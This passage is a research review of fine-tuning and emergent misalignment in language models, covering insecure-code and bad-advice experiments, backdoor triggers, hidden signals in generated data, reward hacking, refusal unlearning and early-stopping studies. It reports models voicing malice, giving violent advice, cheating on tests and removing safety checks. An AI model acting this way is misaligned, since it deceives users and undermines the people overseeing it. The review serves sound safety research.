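Qi and colleagues used a different system prompt (the standing instructions placed before a conversation) for each type of data. Before fine-tuning, GPT-3.5 Turbo's rate ranged from 0% to 5.5% depending on the prompt. For each type of data, they trained and tested with the same prompt, so comparisons are fair within each row of the table but less so between rows. Because the prompts matched, the results also don't show how the model will behave when a company deploys it with a different one.

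The learning rate can matter as much as the data. When Qi and colleagues raised it from 0.00002 to 0.00005 and used smaller batches, fine-tuning on Alpaca generally weakened safety more. More epochs didn't always increase the harmful-response rate, perhaps because overfitting made the model worse at answering harmful requests. Guo and colleagues cite a 2025 paper in which Kim and colleagues attribute much of the loss of safety to aggressive training settings. Anyone comparing two datasets should therefore find a reasonable learning rate for each and report task performance alongside harm.

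Different scoring methods can give very different results for the same model. Wang, Hu and colleagues counted answers without a refusal phrase and had a judge model rate harm from 1 to 5. In one run, 94% of the answers contained no refusal phrase, but the average harm score was only 2.47. Many of the answers evidently contained neither a refusal nor much harmful help. Results also depend on the test prompts. After training on harmful data, Goel and colleagues' models had an average harm score of 0.83 on HEx-PHI but 0.41 on BeaverTails. Across the models that Hossain and colleagues tampered with, increases in StrongREJECT scores correlated at only 0.54 to 0.71 with increases on three other safety benchmarks.

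### Small models and single measurements

Nearly all these experiments use open models with 8 billion parameters or fewer. The only closed model tested is GPT-3.5 Turbo, and those results date from 2023. The trials on models of 32 and 70 billion parameters mostly used harmful data, so they provide little evidence about whether benign fine-tuning weakens the safety of large assistants. Experiments on downloaded weights also leave out the safeguards available to companies that sell fine-tuning, which can screen the data and test the finished model.

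Most studies also measure safety only once, at the end of training, so their conclusions can depend on when training stops. Guo and colleagues' LoRA run on Llama-3.1-8B looked harmless after 100 examples but clearly harmful after 5,000. In some of Wang, Hu and colleagues' runs on Llama-3.2-3B, harmful compliance rose early but had largely receded by update 300, so measuring only at the start and end would have missed the rise.

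## Experiments in which narrow training changed broad behaviour

Betley and colleagues first reported emergent misalignment in February 2025 and published a further study of it in *Nature* in January 2026. They fine-tuned OpenAI's GPT-4o to write code with security holes, then asked it questions unrelated to code. Some of its answers praised Nazi ideology or claimed that AIs should enslave humans, and others gave violent advice in response to harmless questions.

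### The insecure-code experiment

The training set has 6,000 requests for help with Python tasks, each answered only with code that contains a vulnerability. Betley and colleagues told referees, in replies published in *Nature*'s *Peer Review File*, that they removed all comments, inspected the variable names and searched for security-related words. Nothing in the text therefore labels the code as dangerous. After training, GPT-4o wrote insecure code on more than 80% of held-out tasks, which the original model rarely did.

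The main test consists of eight open-ended questions, such as what the model would do as ruler of the world. Betley and colleagues sampled answers at temperature 1 and had GPT-4o score each one from 0 to 100 for alignment with human values. They counted answers that scored below 30 as misaligned. They also used a second prompt to score coherence, and discarded answers whose coherence score was below 50.

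By this measure, the fine-tuned GPT-4o gave misaligned answers 20% of the time, and the original never did. The rate was about 50% for GPT-4.1, a newer model, but very low for GPT-3.5 and GPT-4o-mini. Smaller open models such as Qwen2.5-Coder-32B-Instruct also changed, though less than GPT-4o. The insecure-code models also did worse than the controls on two larger benchmarks, TruthfulQA and Machiavelli, which tests for unethical choices in social situations.

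### What the controls rule out

Betley and colleagues tested whether any further training on code damages a model's alignment by training other models on secure answers to the same 6,000 prompts. These models did not become misaligned.

A more demanding control kept the insecure code and changed only the request, so that the user asked for vulnerable code, for instance to teach a class. Models trained on this data didn't become broadly misaligned either, so the code alone can't explain the misalignment. Betley and colleagues suggest the implied intent matters, because an assistant looks malicious when it slips security holes into the program of a user who didn't ask for them.

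One of *Nature*'s referees objected in the *Peer Review File* that this reads too much into the model. The harmless request may act as a strong cue that ties the new behaviour to one context. Another possibility, based on Ren and Sutherland's formula, is that training changes the weights less when a user asks for insecure code, because GPT-4o probably gives that code a higher probability, which leaves a smaller gap between prediction and target. Comparing two models that had moved equally far from the original would help to separate the effect of the size of the change from the effect of its meaning.

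As another control, Betley and colleagues fine-tuned "jailbroken" models to comply with harmful requests, to test whether the insecure-code models had merely lost their refusals. The jailbroken models complied but didn't show the same broad misalignment, while the insecure-code models usually still refused harmful requests. If lost refusal were the cause of the misalignment, the jailbroken models should have given malicious answers too. This also answers another of the referee's objections, that it was unsurprising for damage in one area to spread because earlier work had found a single direction in a model's activations that controls refusal on many topics.

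Betley and colleagues also trained backdoored models that gave misaligned answers only when the user's message contained a trigger, such as a particular word. A model can therefore be misaligned without a general breakdown in its behaviour, and a developer who didn't know the trigger could test it thoroughly and find nothing wrong. According to a referee's summary, the effect did not appear when the examples were in the prompt instead of the training data.

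In the last control, Betley and colleagues tested whether the effect depends on the way developers turn a base model into an assistant. They trained the base version of Qwen2.5-Coder-32B on the insecure code, but it answered every question with code, so they had to embed their questions in a small web application and raise the coherence threshold from 50 to 95. In this setting, the base model trained on insecure code gave misaligned answers at a high rate, while base models trained on secure code did not. Its rate was also higher than the instruct model's.

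The comparison between base and instruct models is not very reliable because the test setting closely resembles the training data. For example, one answer was a line of code that makes a web page display "join my cult", which counts as both insecure code and misalignment. Still, the result makes it unlikely that the effect needs earlier safety training.

### Few questions and imperfect judges

Eight questions are a weak basis for a percentage, especially as Betley and colleagues had used them while developing the dataset, so they preregistered 48 more. The effect persisted on these, but at considerably lower rates. One referee noted that every model except GPT-4o was misaligned about 3% of the time or less. In the *Peer Review File*, Betley and colleagues replied that GPT-4.1 had much higher rates on the same questions. They also argued that they aimed to show that the effect exists, and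 that its exact size depends on the model and the prompt. That is fair, but it means that rates of 20% in one paper and 40% in another aren't directly comparable.

Sampling more answers to the same few questions doesn't solve the problem. Zhang and colleagues fine-tuned Qwen2.5-32B-Instruct on risky financial advice with several learning-rate schedules and tested each run on 24 of the original questions, asking each question 100 times. Runs with lower training loss were usually less aligned, but a run could still score 16 or 17 points higher on alignment, out of 100, than one with a higher loss. On sets of 200 or more questions, the largest such gap was about 4 points, but it rose to between 10 and 19 when they cut those sets to 24 questions. Much of the variation therefore comes from which questions are in the test.

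Betley and colleagues also found that asking GPT-4o to answer in JSON or as a Python string made misaligned answers more common. The Python version increased the rate in every insecure-code model, including some that had shown no misalignment on the plain questions. A good score on the plain questions therefore doesn't guarantee that a model will stay aligned when asked for another format. The result also makes the effect look less general, because it is strongest when the test resembles the training data.

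Betley and colleagues tested their judge on answers from another model, which they had instructed through system prompts to be either evil or helpful and honest. The judge's scores distinguished the two sets of answers. The researchers also read some answers themselves and broadly agreed with the judge's scores, though they found some failures. The system-prompt test used extreme cases, so it provides little evidence about the judge's accuracy on answers that score close to 30.

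Discarding incoherent answers can also inflate the reported rate of misalignment. If 40 of 100 answers are incoherent and 12 of the other 60 are misaligned, the reported rate is 20%, although only 12% of all the answers were coherent and misaligned. Temperature seems to matter less, since GPT-4o remained misaligned in tests at several temperatures, with no clear trend.

### Bad advice in other fields

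Wang, Dupré la Tour and colleagues at OpenAI replaced the code with bad advice in *Persona Features Control Emergent Misalignment* (2025). They had GPT-4o write 6,000 questions in each of eight fields: health, law, education, careers, personal finance, car maintenance, mathematics and science. For each question, it also wrote a correct answer, an obviously wrong one and a subtly wrong one. The obviously wrong answers are often absurd, such as advice never to see a doctor, while the subtly wrong ones contain more technical detail.

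Training GPT-4o on wrong answers in any of the eight fields made it broadly misaligned, while training it on correct answers did not. After training on wrong advice about cars, for example, the model told a user who needed money quickly to rob a bank. Wang and colleagues defined misalignment more strictly than Betley and colleagues, counting malicious intent to harm or control people and the promotion of illegal or unethical acts, but not a mere wish for more power. They used 44 questions and read a sample of high-scoring answers from each model they called misaligned.

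Training on bad advice had similar effects in all eight fields, all larger than the effect of training on insecure code. This doesn't prove that bad advice is worse than bad code, because Wang and colleagues generated the two kinds of data differently, and models trained on code sometimes answer in code, which the grader doesn't count as misaligned.

The subtle errors caused slightly more misalignment than the obvious ones, which matters in practice because a person checking the data is less likely to notice subtle errors. But the difference may come from the scoring. The grader treated satirical or absurd answers as incoherent, and Wang and colleagues replaced incoherent answers with new samples. Models trained on obvious errors gave more satirical or absurd answers, so replacing these probably lowered those models' misalignment scores.

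Wang and colleagues also repeated the experiment on a "helpful-only" GPT-4o, which OpenAI had trained to answer every request and never to refuse harmful ones. It became about as misaligned as the normal version. Before fine-tuning, the model already scored 7% for misalignment, in part because it sometimes recommended suicide to users with ordinary problems, but it was not misaligned across the whole range of questions. Together with Betley and colleagues' base-model result, this is good evidence that emergent misalignment is more than the loss of earlier safety training.

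Turner and colleagues (2025), whose results Betley and colleagues review, made three more datasets, one each of bad medical advice, risky financial advice and dangerous recommendations about extreme sports. Models fine-tuned on these datasets gave misaligned answers up to 40% of the time. According to Wang and colleagues, models as small as 14 billion parameters could reach that rate while 99% of their answers were coherent. This coherence largely removes the worry that emergent misalignment is just a by-product of garbled text.

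Turner and colleagues also found the effect in Qwen, Llama and Gemma models with as few as 0.5 billion parameters. The effect generally grew with model size, except in the Gemma family. Small models can therefore become misaligned, although GPT-4o-mini had hardly changed after training on insecure code. In one experiment, they produced the effect by training only a rank-1 LoRA update to a single weight matrix. For a 4,096 by 4,096 matrix, that means training 8,192 numbers. Such a simple change makes it easier to look for a cause inside the model.

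Chua and colleagues (2025) tested subtly harmful advice on two models. Betley and colleagues give their results in the *Peer Review File*:

| Model | Medical advice | Legal advice | Security advice |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-32B | 18% | 5% | 14% |
| GPT-4.1 | 48% | 40% | 51% |

Some of these differences may reflect how well each model learned the bad advice. *Is Persona Generalization Predictable?* (2026) measures how often a model gives unsafe answers in the field it trained on, $r_{\text{in}}$, and in another field, $r_{\text{out}}$. For each pair of fields, the two rates follow roughly the same line across model families, sizes and common training settings, once each rate is converted with the inverse of the normal distribution function, $\Phi^{-1}$:

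$$\Phi^{-1}(r_{\text{out}}) \approx a + b\,\Phi^{-1}(r_{\text{in}})$$

If $a = -1$ and $b = 0.8$ (illustrative values), a model that gives unsafe medical advice half the time would give unsafe advice about home repairs 16% of the time. If it gave unsafe medical advice 90% of the time, the figure for home repairs would be 51%. A model can therefore look more resistant to the spread of bad behaviour only because it has learned the training task less well. This result holds for full fine-tuning and concerns spread from one field to another. It may not extend to questions about ruling the world.

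### Datasets that are only partly bad

Companies rarely fine-tune on data in which every answer is wrong, so Wang and colleagues mixed correct and incorrect answers, keeping the total at 6,000. With health advice, mild misalignment appeared once a quarter of the answers were subtly wrong, whereas with code it appeared only once three quarters of the answers were insecure.

Developers can't rely on these figures as a safe limit. The team tested only two kinds of data at one dataset size, and they point out that earlier work on data poisoning changed models' behaviour with much smaller fractions of bad data. They also found signs of change inside the model when only 5% of the data was bad and the misalignment score was still 0%.

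### Does the data carry a hidden signal?

In most of these experiments, a language model wrote the bad answers, so the fine-tuned model may have learned something other than their content. Betley and colleagues' second dataset raises this possibility in an extreme form. They told GPT-4o to be "evil and misaligned", had it continue 14,927 number sequences, and removed the instruction from the data. Numbers with bad associations, such as 666 and 911, were common in the sequences it wrote. Models trained on these sequences gave misaligned answers, mostly when the questions also contained numbers and asked for short lists. Sequences that GPT-4o wrote with a helpful instruction, or with none, had almost no effect.

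The bad associations may not be necessary. *Language models transmit behavioural traits through hidden signals in data* describes a similar experiment in which the numbers were generated by a GPT-4.1 model that had become misaligned after training on insecure code. The researchers removed every sequence containing a number on a list of numbers with negative associations. Training on the remaining sequences, which would look harmless to a person reading them, could still cause misalignment.

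Wang and colleagues consider a related explanation for their own results. They had asked GPT-4o to write bad advice, and training on that advice might transfer some of the instructed model's character. To test this, they used reinforcement learning, which doesn't require bad answers written in advance. OpenAI's o3-mini, a model that reasons before it answers, wrote its own responses, and a grader scored them, rewarding wrong ones. The model still became misaligned in many of the fields tested.

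Wang and colleagues also trained models with reinforcement learning, in which a model learns from scores given to its own answers. A single score carries far less information than a written answer, so hidden signals in the training text can't be the whole explanation for the misalignment. Later checkpoints became less coherent, so the team reported the last one whose incoherence stayed under a fixed limit. A helpful-only o3-mini, which had no safety training, became much more misaligned than the normal version, although safety training had made little difference with supervised fine-tuning (SFT). The team suggests that a model's initial behaviour matters more when it learns from its own answers.

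### Cheating without open malice

Wang and colleagues also studied reward hacking, in which a model gets a high score by exploiting a flaw in how its work is checked. They trained GPT-4o on 6,000 synthetic coding examples that cheat on tests in ways such as skipping them or writing in the expected answers. They also examined a version of o3-mini that had learned to cheat about 80% of the time during reinforcement learning on programming tasks.

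Both models scored 0% on the main misalignment test, but on tests of deception they did worse than matched models that hadn't learned to cheat. They more often gave confident answers to questions that required tools they didn't have, and more often removed safety checks that got in the way of an assigned objective. GPT-4o also invented facts about events after its training data ended more often, though o3-mini did not.

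These results partly conflict with a 2025 study by Taylor and colleagues, which, according to Betley and colleagues, found emergent misalignment after training on reward hacking. The two studies used different examples of cheating, and either result may depend on details of the data.

The choice of test also matters, because misaligned models misbehave in different ways. Wang and colleagues found that models trained on insecure code more often expressed a desire for control, while those trained on bad advice more often gave harmful recommendations. *Not All Misalignment Is Alike* (2026) therefore proposes a benchmark with separate scores for eight kinds of misaligned behaviour. It compares each harmful dataset with a matched harmless one and reports coherence, general ability and refusals separately.

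### Answers written by people

People's real mistakes are a better test of what might happen by accident. Wang and colleagues fine-tuned GPT-4o on several human-written datasets, including 6,000 vulnerable functions from public software and about 5,000 poor answers to mathematics questions. Misalignment scores rose after only 5 to 10 updates, but so did incoherence. Among checkpoints below their incoherence limit, fewer than 1% of answers were misaligned for every dataset.

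They conclude that this is probably a different effect. The faulty datasets produced only slightly more misalignment than the good ones, and not consistently. Many of the answers were less malicious. For example, one model trained on harmless Python functions advised a user to urinate on his own lawn to keep a neighbour away. Training on the human answers caused less incoherence and misalignment after GPT-4o had lightly reworded them. The cause may therefore be the text's unfamiliar style more than its errors.

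The incoherence limit makes the result less reassuring. If a model exceeds the limit after ten updates, the checkpoint that passes has barely been trained on the faulty answers. True emergent misalignment might have appeared later in a run that stayed coherent, and Wang and colleagues don't rule this out.

Zhang and colleagues did find broad misalignment with human-written data. They built two training sets from the same chemistry questions on an online forum, one with the highest-voted answers and one with the lowest-voted. Training on either set made the models broadly misaligned, but the effect was stronger with the lowest-voted answers.

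The result for the high-voted answers is hard to explain as learned malice, since these were presumably the most useful answers. It may be closer to the damage from unfamiliar text that Wang and colleagues describe. Zhang and colleagues instruct their harmlessness judge not to count gibberish as harmful, which helps separate harm from incoherence, but a damaged model can still give dangerous advice. Their other main score, for agreement with human values, depends partly on coherence. The extra harm from the low-voted answers is better evidence that answer quality matters, because both sets of answers were to the same questions, but the sets may also differ in length and tone.

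### Unlearning refusals on one topic

A developer may want a model to stop refusing on one topic, for example so that security professionals can use it. Mushtaq, Ramakrishna and colleagues (2025), in *From Narrow Unlearning to Emergent Misalignment*, tried to do this without training on any harmful answers. They collected a model's own refusals on a topic and used negative preference optimization, an unlearning method, to make them less likely. Its loss multiplies the ordinary push against each refusal by

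$$w = \frac{2r^{\beta}}{1 + r^{\beta}}$$

$r$ is the refusal's current probability divided by its probability under the original model, and $\beta$ is a positive constant. The weight starts at 1 and shrinks as the refusal becomes less likely, which keeps the method from lowering the refusal's probability indefinitely. The table shows how often the models refused test prompts on four topics. The "Safety" category contains 637 prompts from several public safety benchmarks.

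| Model | Unlearned topic | Cybersecurity | Safety | Bias | Toxicity |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Mistral-7B | None | 67% | 94% | 96.5% | 100% |
| Mistral-7B | Cybersecurity | 6% | 64% | 94.5% | 99% |
| Mistral-7B | Safety | 10% | 37% | 39.5% | 96.5% |
| Qwen2.5-7B | None | 93% | 98% | 100% | 100% |
| Qwen2.5-7B | Cybersecurity | 10% | 91% | 94.5% | 100% |
| Qwen2.5-7B | Safety | 13% | 18% | 62% | 71% |

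Unlearning cybersecurity refusals had fairly limited effects elsewhere, except that Mistral also refused fewer safety prompts. Unlearning safety refusals had much broader effects. In Mistral, it also removed most cybersecurity refusals. General knowledge, as measured by MMLU, hardly changed. After safety unlearning, Qwen also refused 10.5% of harmless prompts, down from 51.5%, which suggests that the training had weakened refusal in general.

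The effects of ordinary fine-tuning on compliant answers spread in a similar way, so the unlearning method isn't the only cause. Adding examples of refusals on the other topics to the training data only partly restored refusals on those topics. Mistral's refusal rate recovered to 69.5% on cybersecurity but only to 56.5% on bias.

Mushtaq and colleagues call this emergent misalignment, but they measured only refusals, so their results don't show that the models became hostile or deceptive. The results fit the referee's argument about a shared refusal direction much better than Betley and colleagues' results do, and they belong with the loss of refusals described in the previous section.

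### Broad changes that are not malicious

*Is Persona Generalization Predictable?* reports that excessive sycophancy, the habit of flattering or agreeing with users, can also spread from one field to others, so the effect of narrow data isn't limited to harmful behaviour. A separate 2025 paper by Betley and several co-authors uses the term "weird generalization". Zhang and colleagues cite that paper for the general pattern in which narrow behaviour in the training data leads to broader behaviour in the model.

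Narrow training can also improve broad behaviour. Wang and colleagues cite a 2024 study by Joshi and colleagues in which fine-tuning a model on one set of facts could make it more truthful about unrelated ones. Wang and colleagues also trained their misaligned insecure-code model on correct health advice. Its misalignment score fell to 0.5% after 35 updates, even though health advice, like insecure code, is unrelated to misaligned answers about ruling the world.

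Developers rely on the same tendency to generalise when they train an assistant. Training on examples of instructions and good answers is useful because the model then follows instructions in fields the examples never covered. A fine-tuning method that limited what a model learned to the field of its training examples would prevent emergent misalignment, but it would also make instruction training much less useful.

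## Checkpoint studies of when broad changes appear

Checkpoint studies can show whether a model becomes misaligned while it is learning its task or only afterwards. Researchers test each checkpoint on the training task and on unrelated questions, then compare how the two sets of results change over training. If the model learns the task first, a developer can use early stopping, which means keeping an earlier checkpoint that does the job and still behaves well. This doesn't work if both changes happen together, because no such checkpoint exists.

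### Insecure code in thirteen models

In *Overtrained, Not Misaligned*, Schreiber and Goldstein (2026) fine-tuned GPT-4o and 12 open models on insecure code. The open models came from the Llama, Qwen, DeepSeek and GPT-OSS families. They range from 4 billion to 671 billion parameters in the paper's results, though its abstract gives the smallest as 8 billion.

A second copy of each model, trained on secure code, served as a control. A model counted as misaligned only if its insecure-code copy scored significantly worse than this control. The open models were each trained with LoRA for one epoch of 5,400 examples, or about 40 updates, and all but one had results for two random seeds.

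The test has 240 unfinished sentences, a format that works for base models as well as assistants. One begins "If someone betrayed me after I trusted them, I would". DeepSeek-V3.1 trained on secure code wrote about ending the friendship, while the version trained on insecure code wrote about threatening the person with a gun. Each model completed every sentence three times, and Claude Haiku 4.5 scored the completions from 0 to 10 for alignment. A second judge model's scores agreed only moderately with Haiku's.

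The table shows how many points lower the insecure-code copy scored than its control. An asterisk marks a statistically significant gap.

| Model | Parameters | First seed | Second seed |
|---|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek-V3.1 | 671 billion | 3.06* | 4.42* |
| Qwen3-235B | 235 billion | 1.02* | 1.21* |
| Llama-3.1-70B | 70 billion | 0.99 | 2.06* |
| DeepSeek-V3.1-Base | 671 billion | 1.34 | 2.29* |
| Qwen3-30B-Base | 30 billion | 0.34 | 1.00* |
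| Seven others | 4 to 120 billion | −1.46 to 0.33 | −0.48 to 0.35 |

Only two of the 12 open models were misaligned on both seeds. GPT-4o also became misaligned, though it gave misaligned answers to Betley and colleagues' eight questions 7.5% of the time, compared with 20% in the original study.

The count of two depends partly on the significance cut-off. Llama-3.1-70B's first run had a gap of 0.99 points and narrowly missed the cut-off (p = 0.051), while Qwen3-235B's first run had a gap of 1.02 points and met it.

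### Task learning and early stopping

To follow the task, Schreiber and Goldstein scored the security of the code that each checkpoint wrote, $C_t$, and calculated how much of the final change had already happened:

$$\text{task progress} = \frac{C_0 - C_t}{C_0 - C_{\text{final}}}$$

For each of the seven misaligned runs, they then took the latest checkpoint without a significant gap and called it safe.

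| Model and seed | Safe checkpoint, out of 40 updates | Task progress |
|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek-V3.1, first | 8 | 93.3% |
| DeepSeek-V3.1, second | 8 | 100% |
| DeepSeek-V3.1-Base, second | 36 | 98.5% |
| Qwen3-235B, first | 24 | 96.6% |
| Qwen3-235B, second | 12 | 75.1% |
| Qwen3-30B-Base, second | 32 | 100% |
| Llama-3.1-70B, second | 28 | 87.2% |

On average, the models had made 93% of their task progress by the safe checkpoint. In five of the seven runs, stopping there would have avoided measurable misalignment and kept at least 90% of the task performance.

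Misalignment appeared after the models had mostly learned the task, which was not always late in training. DeepSeek-V3.1 had nearly finished learning to write insecure code after 8 updates, or about 1,000 examples, and misalignment set in soon afterwards. The word "overtrained" in the title is slightly misleading, because each run lasted a single epoch and the models did not train repeatedly on the same examples.

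Schreiber and Goldstein chose the safe checkpoint by searching backwards from the end of the run and stopping at the first checkpoint without a significant gap, which biases the choice towards late checkpoints. If a model was misaligned at updates 12 to 24 but happened to score better at 28, they would call update 28 safe. A more cautious method would search forwards and choose the last checkpoint before the first significant gap.

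A gap can also be large without being statistically significant. The p-value for DeepSeek-V3.1-Base's second run implies that a gap at the end of training had to exceed roughly 1.7 points to be significant. If the test was equally imprecise at update 36, the "safe" checkpoint could have been more misaligned than Qwen3-235B was at the end of either run. The estimates for DeepSeek-V3.1 are more convincing because its final gaps were large. In its first run, the gap also stayed near zero until update 8 and then widened sharply.

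Early stopping may also hide misalignment without preventing it. Schreiber and Goldstein gave the early-stopped models system prompts telling them to be evil or malicious. With the "evil" prompt, the early-stopped DeepSeek-V3.1 gave misaligned answers 45% of the time, closer to the secure-code control (36%) than to the fully trained model (74%). With hostile or insecure-code prompts, the early-stopped Qwen3-235B had rates of 43–48%, close to the fully trained model's 52–53% and far above the control's 21–27%. Training on insecure code had evidently already changed this Qwen checkpoint in a way that the ordinary test did not detect.

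Thirteen runs got significantly worse on TruthfulQA. In 11 of them, an earlier checkpoint showed no significant decline and had made an average of 99% of the task progress. In the other two, truthfulness fell almost at once. By the last checkpoint before the significant decline, DeepSeek-V3.1-Base had made only 5.9% of its task progress and Llama-3.1-70B had made none. Of the 15 runs that declined on TruthfulQA or the alignment test, only 5 declined on both, so a developer who monitors only one test can miss a decline on the other.

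OpenAI's fine-tuning service doesn't provide intermediate checkpoints in the form this method needs, so for GPT-4o the researchers cut the learning rate to 0.03 times the default. The model kept 97.7% of its task performance, and the alignment gap shrank from 2.38 points to 0.56. A lower learning rate can therefore remove most of the effect, but because the researchers could test only the finished model, they couldn't determine when misalignment appears.

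### Bad advice leaves less room to stop

Schreiber and Goldstein's second experiment weakens the case for early stopping. When they trained the 12 open models on reckless medical advice, every one became misaligned. The last safe checkpoint came after no more than four updates, when the training loss had fallen by an average of only 39% of its eventual drop. DeepSeek-V3.1-Base had no safe checkpoint, and none of the other models had one that achieved 90% of the drop.

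Schreiber and Goldstein attribute the difference to subject matter. The alignment test measures disregard for people's safety, which reckless medical advice shows more directly than insecure code does. This is plausible, but they compared only two kinds of data. Because the test measures something close to the medical training task, part of the early "misalignment" may just be the model learning that task. Truthfulness again declined later. Of the six models with a safe checkpoint on TruthfulQA, four kept at least 90% of the progress.

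*Trait-space Monitoring for Emergent Misalignment During Supervised Finetuning* (Nghiem, Ho and colleagues, 2026) also reports that models fine-tuned on bad advice became misaligned early in training. The researchers trained four models of 7 to 9 billion parameters on 1,000 examples per run for two epochs, using three seeds and saving 13 checkpoints per run. They called a checkpoint dangerous if more than 6% of its scored answers were misaligned. Of the 468 checkpoints from three held-out datasets, 217 were dangerous by this definition.

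One of those datasets, the number sequences with bad associations, didn't make these models misaligned, so almost all the dangerous checkpoints came from the 24 runs on financial and professional advice. On average, about 9 of the 13 checkpoints in each of those runs were dangerous. The models in those runs were misaligned for most of their training, and a developer would have had to stop very early to avoid this.

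### Is there a size threshold?

Schreiber and Goldstein report a correlation of 0.67 between model size and the alignment gap after training on insecure code. They found consistent misalignment only in models above 200 billion parameters and suggest that a model needs a certain capacity before the effect appears reliably.

The correlation is based on 13 models and depends heavily on the largest ones. Among the nine open models below 200 billion parameters, the correlation between size and the average gap in the results is only about 0.3, which is weak evidence of a trend with so few models. The analysis also uses an outside estimate of 200 billion parameters for GPT-4o, whose size OpenAI has not published. Schreiber and Goldstein acknowledge that the result could come from the two largest effects, in DeepSeek-V3.1 and GPT-4o, or from differences between model families.

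Each model also had a different learning rate, set by a rule that depends on the model, so differences that seem to come from size may come from how strongly each model was trained.

Even with insecure code, a threshold of 200 billion parameters is hard to reconcile with other experiments. Betley and colleagues saw misalignment in Qwen2.5-Coder-32B-Instruct. Zhang and colleagues trained the same model on insecure code and scored the harmlessness of its answers out of 100. The average fell from 97 to 80 on a question about making money quickly, and from 100 to 78 on one asking the model for its wish. They didn't train a secure-code control, so some of the decline could come from fine-tuning on code in general.

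Experiments with other training data show no sign of a threshold at that scale. Fine-tuning on the medical advice misaligned every open model that Schreiber and Goldstein tried, including one with 4 billion parameters, and Turner and colleagues' bad-advice datasets misaligned models as small as 0.5 billion. Size may still affect how strong the misalignment is. In the medical experiment, the correlation between model size and the alignment gap was 0.90. By contrast, Schreiber and Goldstein cite a 2025 study by Dickson and colleagues of models with 1 to 32 billion parameters, in which larger models tended to be less misaligned, though the trend was not statistically significant.

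The choice of data can also matter more than size. Nghiem and colleagues found that an 8-billion-parameter Llama model gave misaligned answers 4.0% of the time after training on insecure code and 29.2% of the time after training on subtly harmful professional advice. With their 6% cut-off, a study using only the insecure code would have classified the model as safe.

### Misalignment as the training loss falls

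Zhang and colleagues studied the same question by comparing misalignment with training loss. They trained two 32-billion-parameter Qwen models and Phi-4, a smaller model from Microsoft, on insecure code, bad advice and forum answers about chemistry. They found that, in most cases, misalignment rose by about the same amount each time the loss halved.

A curve like this makes misalignment seem to emerge late, even though it grows by the same amount each time the loss halves. Suppose the loss falls from 1.6 to 0.2, which is three halvings, and each halving adds a third of the final misalignment. The first two halvings account for 86% of the fall in loss, so the last third of the misalignment appears during the remaining 14%.

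If the loss determines misalignment, changing how the model reaches that loss shouldn't help much. Zhang and colleagues tested this with 29 learning-rate schedules in their experiment on risky financial advice. Some schedules lowered the rate along a smooth curve, with or without restarts, and others repeatedly raised and lowered it. None gave a meaningfully better combination of loss and alignment. On 320 questions about harmful behaviour, alignment scores were lower when the loss was lower, with a correlation of 0.84.

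This is consistent with the early-stopping result. A model stopped early has a higher loss, and Zhang and colleagues' curve predicts less misalignment at that point. Zhang and colleagues used their schedules to test whether a developer can get a low loss without the misalignment that usually comes with it. Schreiber and Goldstein tested how low the loss needs to be for the model to do its task. If the task score levels off while the loss is still falling, a developer can stop there and give up very little task performance.

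The curves in the two studies still have different shapes. In the example above, a model that had completed 93% of its loss reduction would already have about 80% of its final misalignment, but DeepSeek-V3.1's alignment gap was close to zero at 93% of its task progress. Task progress and loss reduction are different measures, so both results could be correct. To check, researchers would need to plot the same checkpoints against both measures, preferably after training on both code and advice.

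Evidence on whether longer training increases misalignment is mixed. *BLOCK-EM* (2026) describes a method that constrains selected internal features during fine-tuning. The method suppressed misalignment for one epoch, but misalignment returned when training continued for several more, which suggests that the amount of training matters. But Betley and colleagues found that extra epochs did not increase misalignment in their models, which is evidence against the view that more training always makes the problem worse. Misalignment may level off once the model has little left to learn from the data.

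### Comparisons with grokking and phase transitions

Betley and colleagues' result on extra epochs came from a comparison with grokking, which Power and colleagues reported in small networks in 2022. In grokking, a network learns its training examples, keeps failing on new ones for a long time, and then abruptly improves on them. Betley and colleagues noticed a similarity in their own experiments, where the training loss had fallen a long way before broad misalignment appeared.

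A referee objected in the *Peer Review File* that the training curves separated after only 40 updates, while grokking usually takes a few thousand. Betley and colleagues replied that they also considered the resemblance to grokking superficial. Weight decay, a penalty that keeps weights small, is important for grokking but was not crucial for emergent misalignment. Training for more epochs is also essential to grokking but made no difference here.

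Other researchers compare the change to a phase transition, such as water freezing. Physicists track a phase transition with an order parameter, a number that describes the system's state and changes sharply at the transition. Arnold and Lörch (2025) applied this idea to a model's behaviour during fine-tuning. Schreiber and Goldstein report that, in this study, style and persona changed first and alignment last, and that alignment accounted for only about 3% of the total change in behaviour.

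If that is right, a measure of how much a model has changed overall will mostly reflect its style. A researcher could mistake a sharp jump in that measure for the start of misalignment. Schreiber and Goldstein also say that alignment degraded "at 97% of training" in that study. Since 97 and 3 add up to 100, they may have misreported a share of the change as a point in training, so that figure needs checking against the original paper.

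Turner and colleagues reported a phase transition in the weights of a rank-1 LoRA. Rao, Gong and colleagues (2026), in *An Emergent Mirage*, tried to reproduce it with Qwen2.5-14B-Instruct and risky financial advice. They followed the direction in which each LoRA vector $v$ was moving by comparing its positions five updates before and after update $t$:

$$c_t = \cos(v_{t-5} - v_t,\; v_{t+5} - v_t)$$

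A value of −1 means the vector kept moving in a straight line, and a value of 1 means it reversed direction. The measure rose sharply around update 200 in the first round of training, but Rao and colleagues found no matching change in misalignment. In later rounds, the measure rose and fell repeatedly, whether the model was becoming more or less aligned.

This is some evidence that a turn in the weights isn't a reliable warning sign. But the comparison isn't clean, because the turn comes from a rank-1 LoRA and the misalignment curve comes from a separate rank-32 model.

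### Repeated good and bad training

In their main experiment, Rao and colleagues trained the model in three rounds, alternating between bad and safe answers to the same 6,000 financial questions and starting with either kind. GPT-4o supplied the safe answers. They tested the model on eight ordinary questions, collecting 50 answers to each.

Training on bad advice quickly made the model misaligned. Training on good advice then sharply reduced the misalignment rate within 5 updates (40 examples), and a second round of bad advice had little effect. Taken at face value, this result would be very encouraging, because brief training would both correct a misaligned model and protect it afterwards.

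But the safe answers were much longer than the risky ones. When Rao and colleagues matched the lengths, the second round of bad advice made the model misaligned again. They saw similar trends with medical advice. So the protection came from the dataset's format, or at least depended on it. Longer answers give the model more tokens to learn from in each example, and may also teach it a style it keeps when the subject changes.

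The correction's effect on the speed of recovery is less clear. According to the abstract, rapid realignment "largely" disappeared after the correction, but according to the caption to the corrected results, realignment occurred soon after the data were matched. Huang and colleagues also found that misaligned models recover quickly on good data. Their test is worth repeating with answers of equal length.

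Rao and colleagues conclude that emergent misalignment is less robust than earlier work suggested. Their results on recovery and lasting protection support this, but those on the initial effect support it much less, because they reproduced that effect with both sizes of LoRA. They also tested only one model on eight questions.

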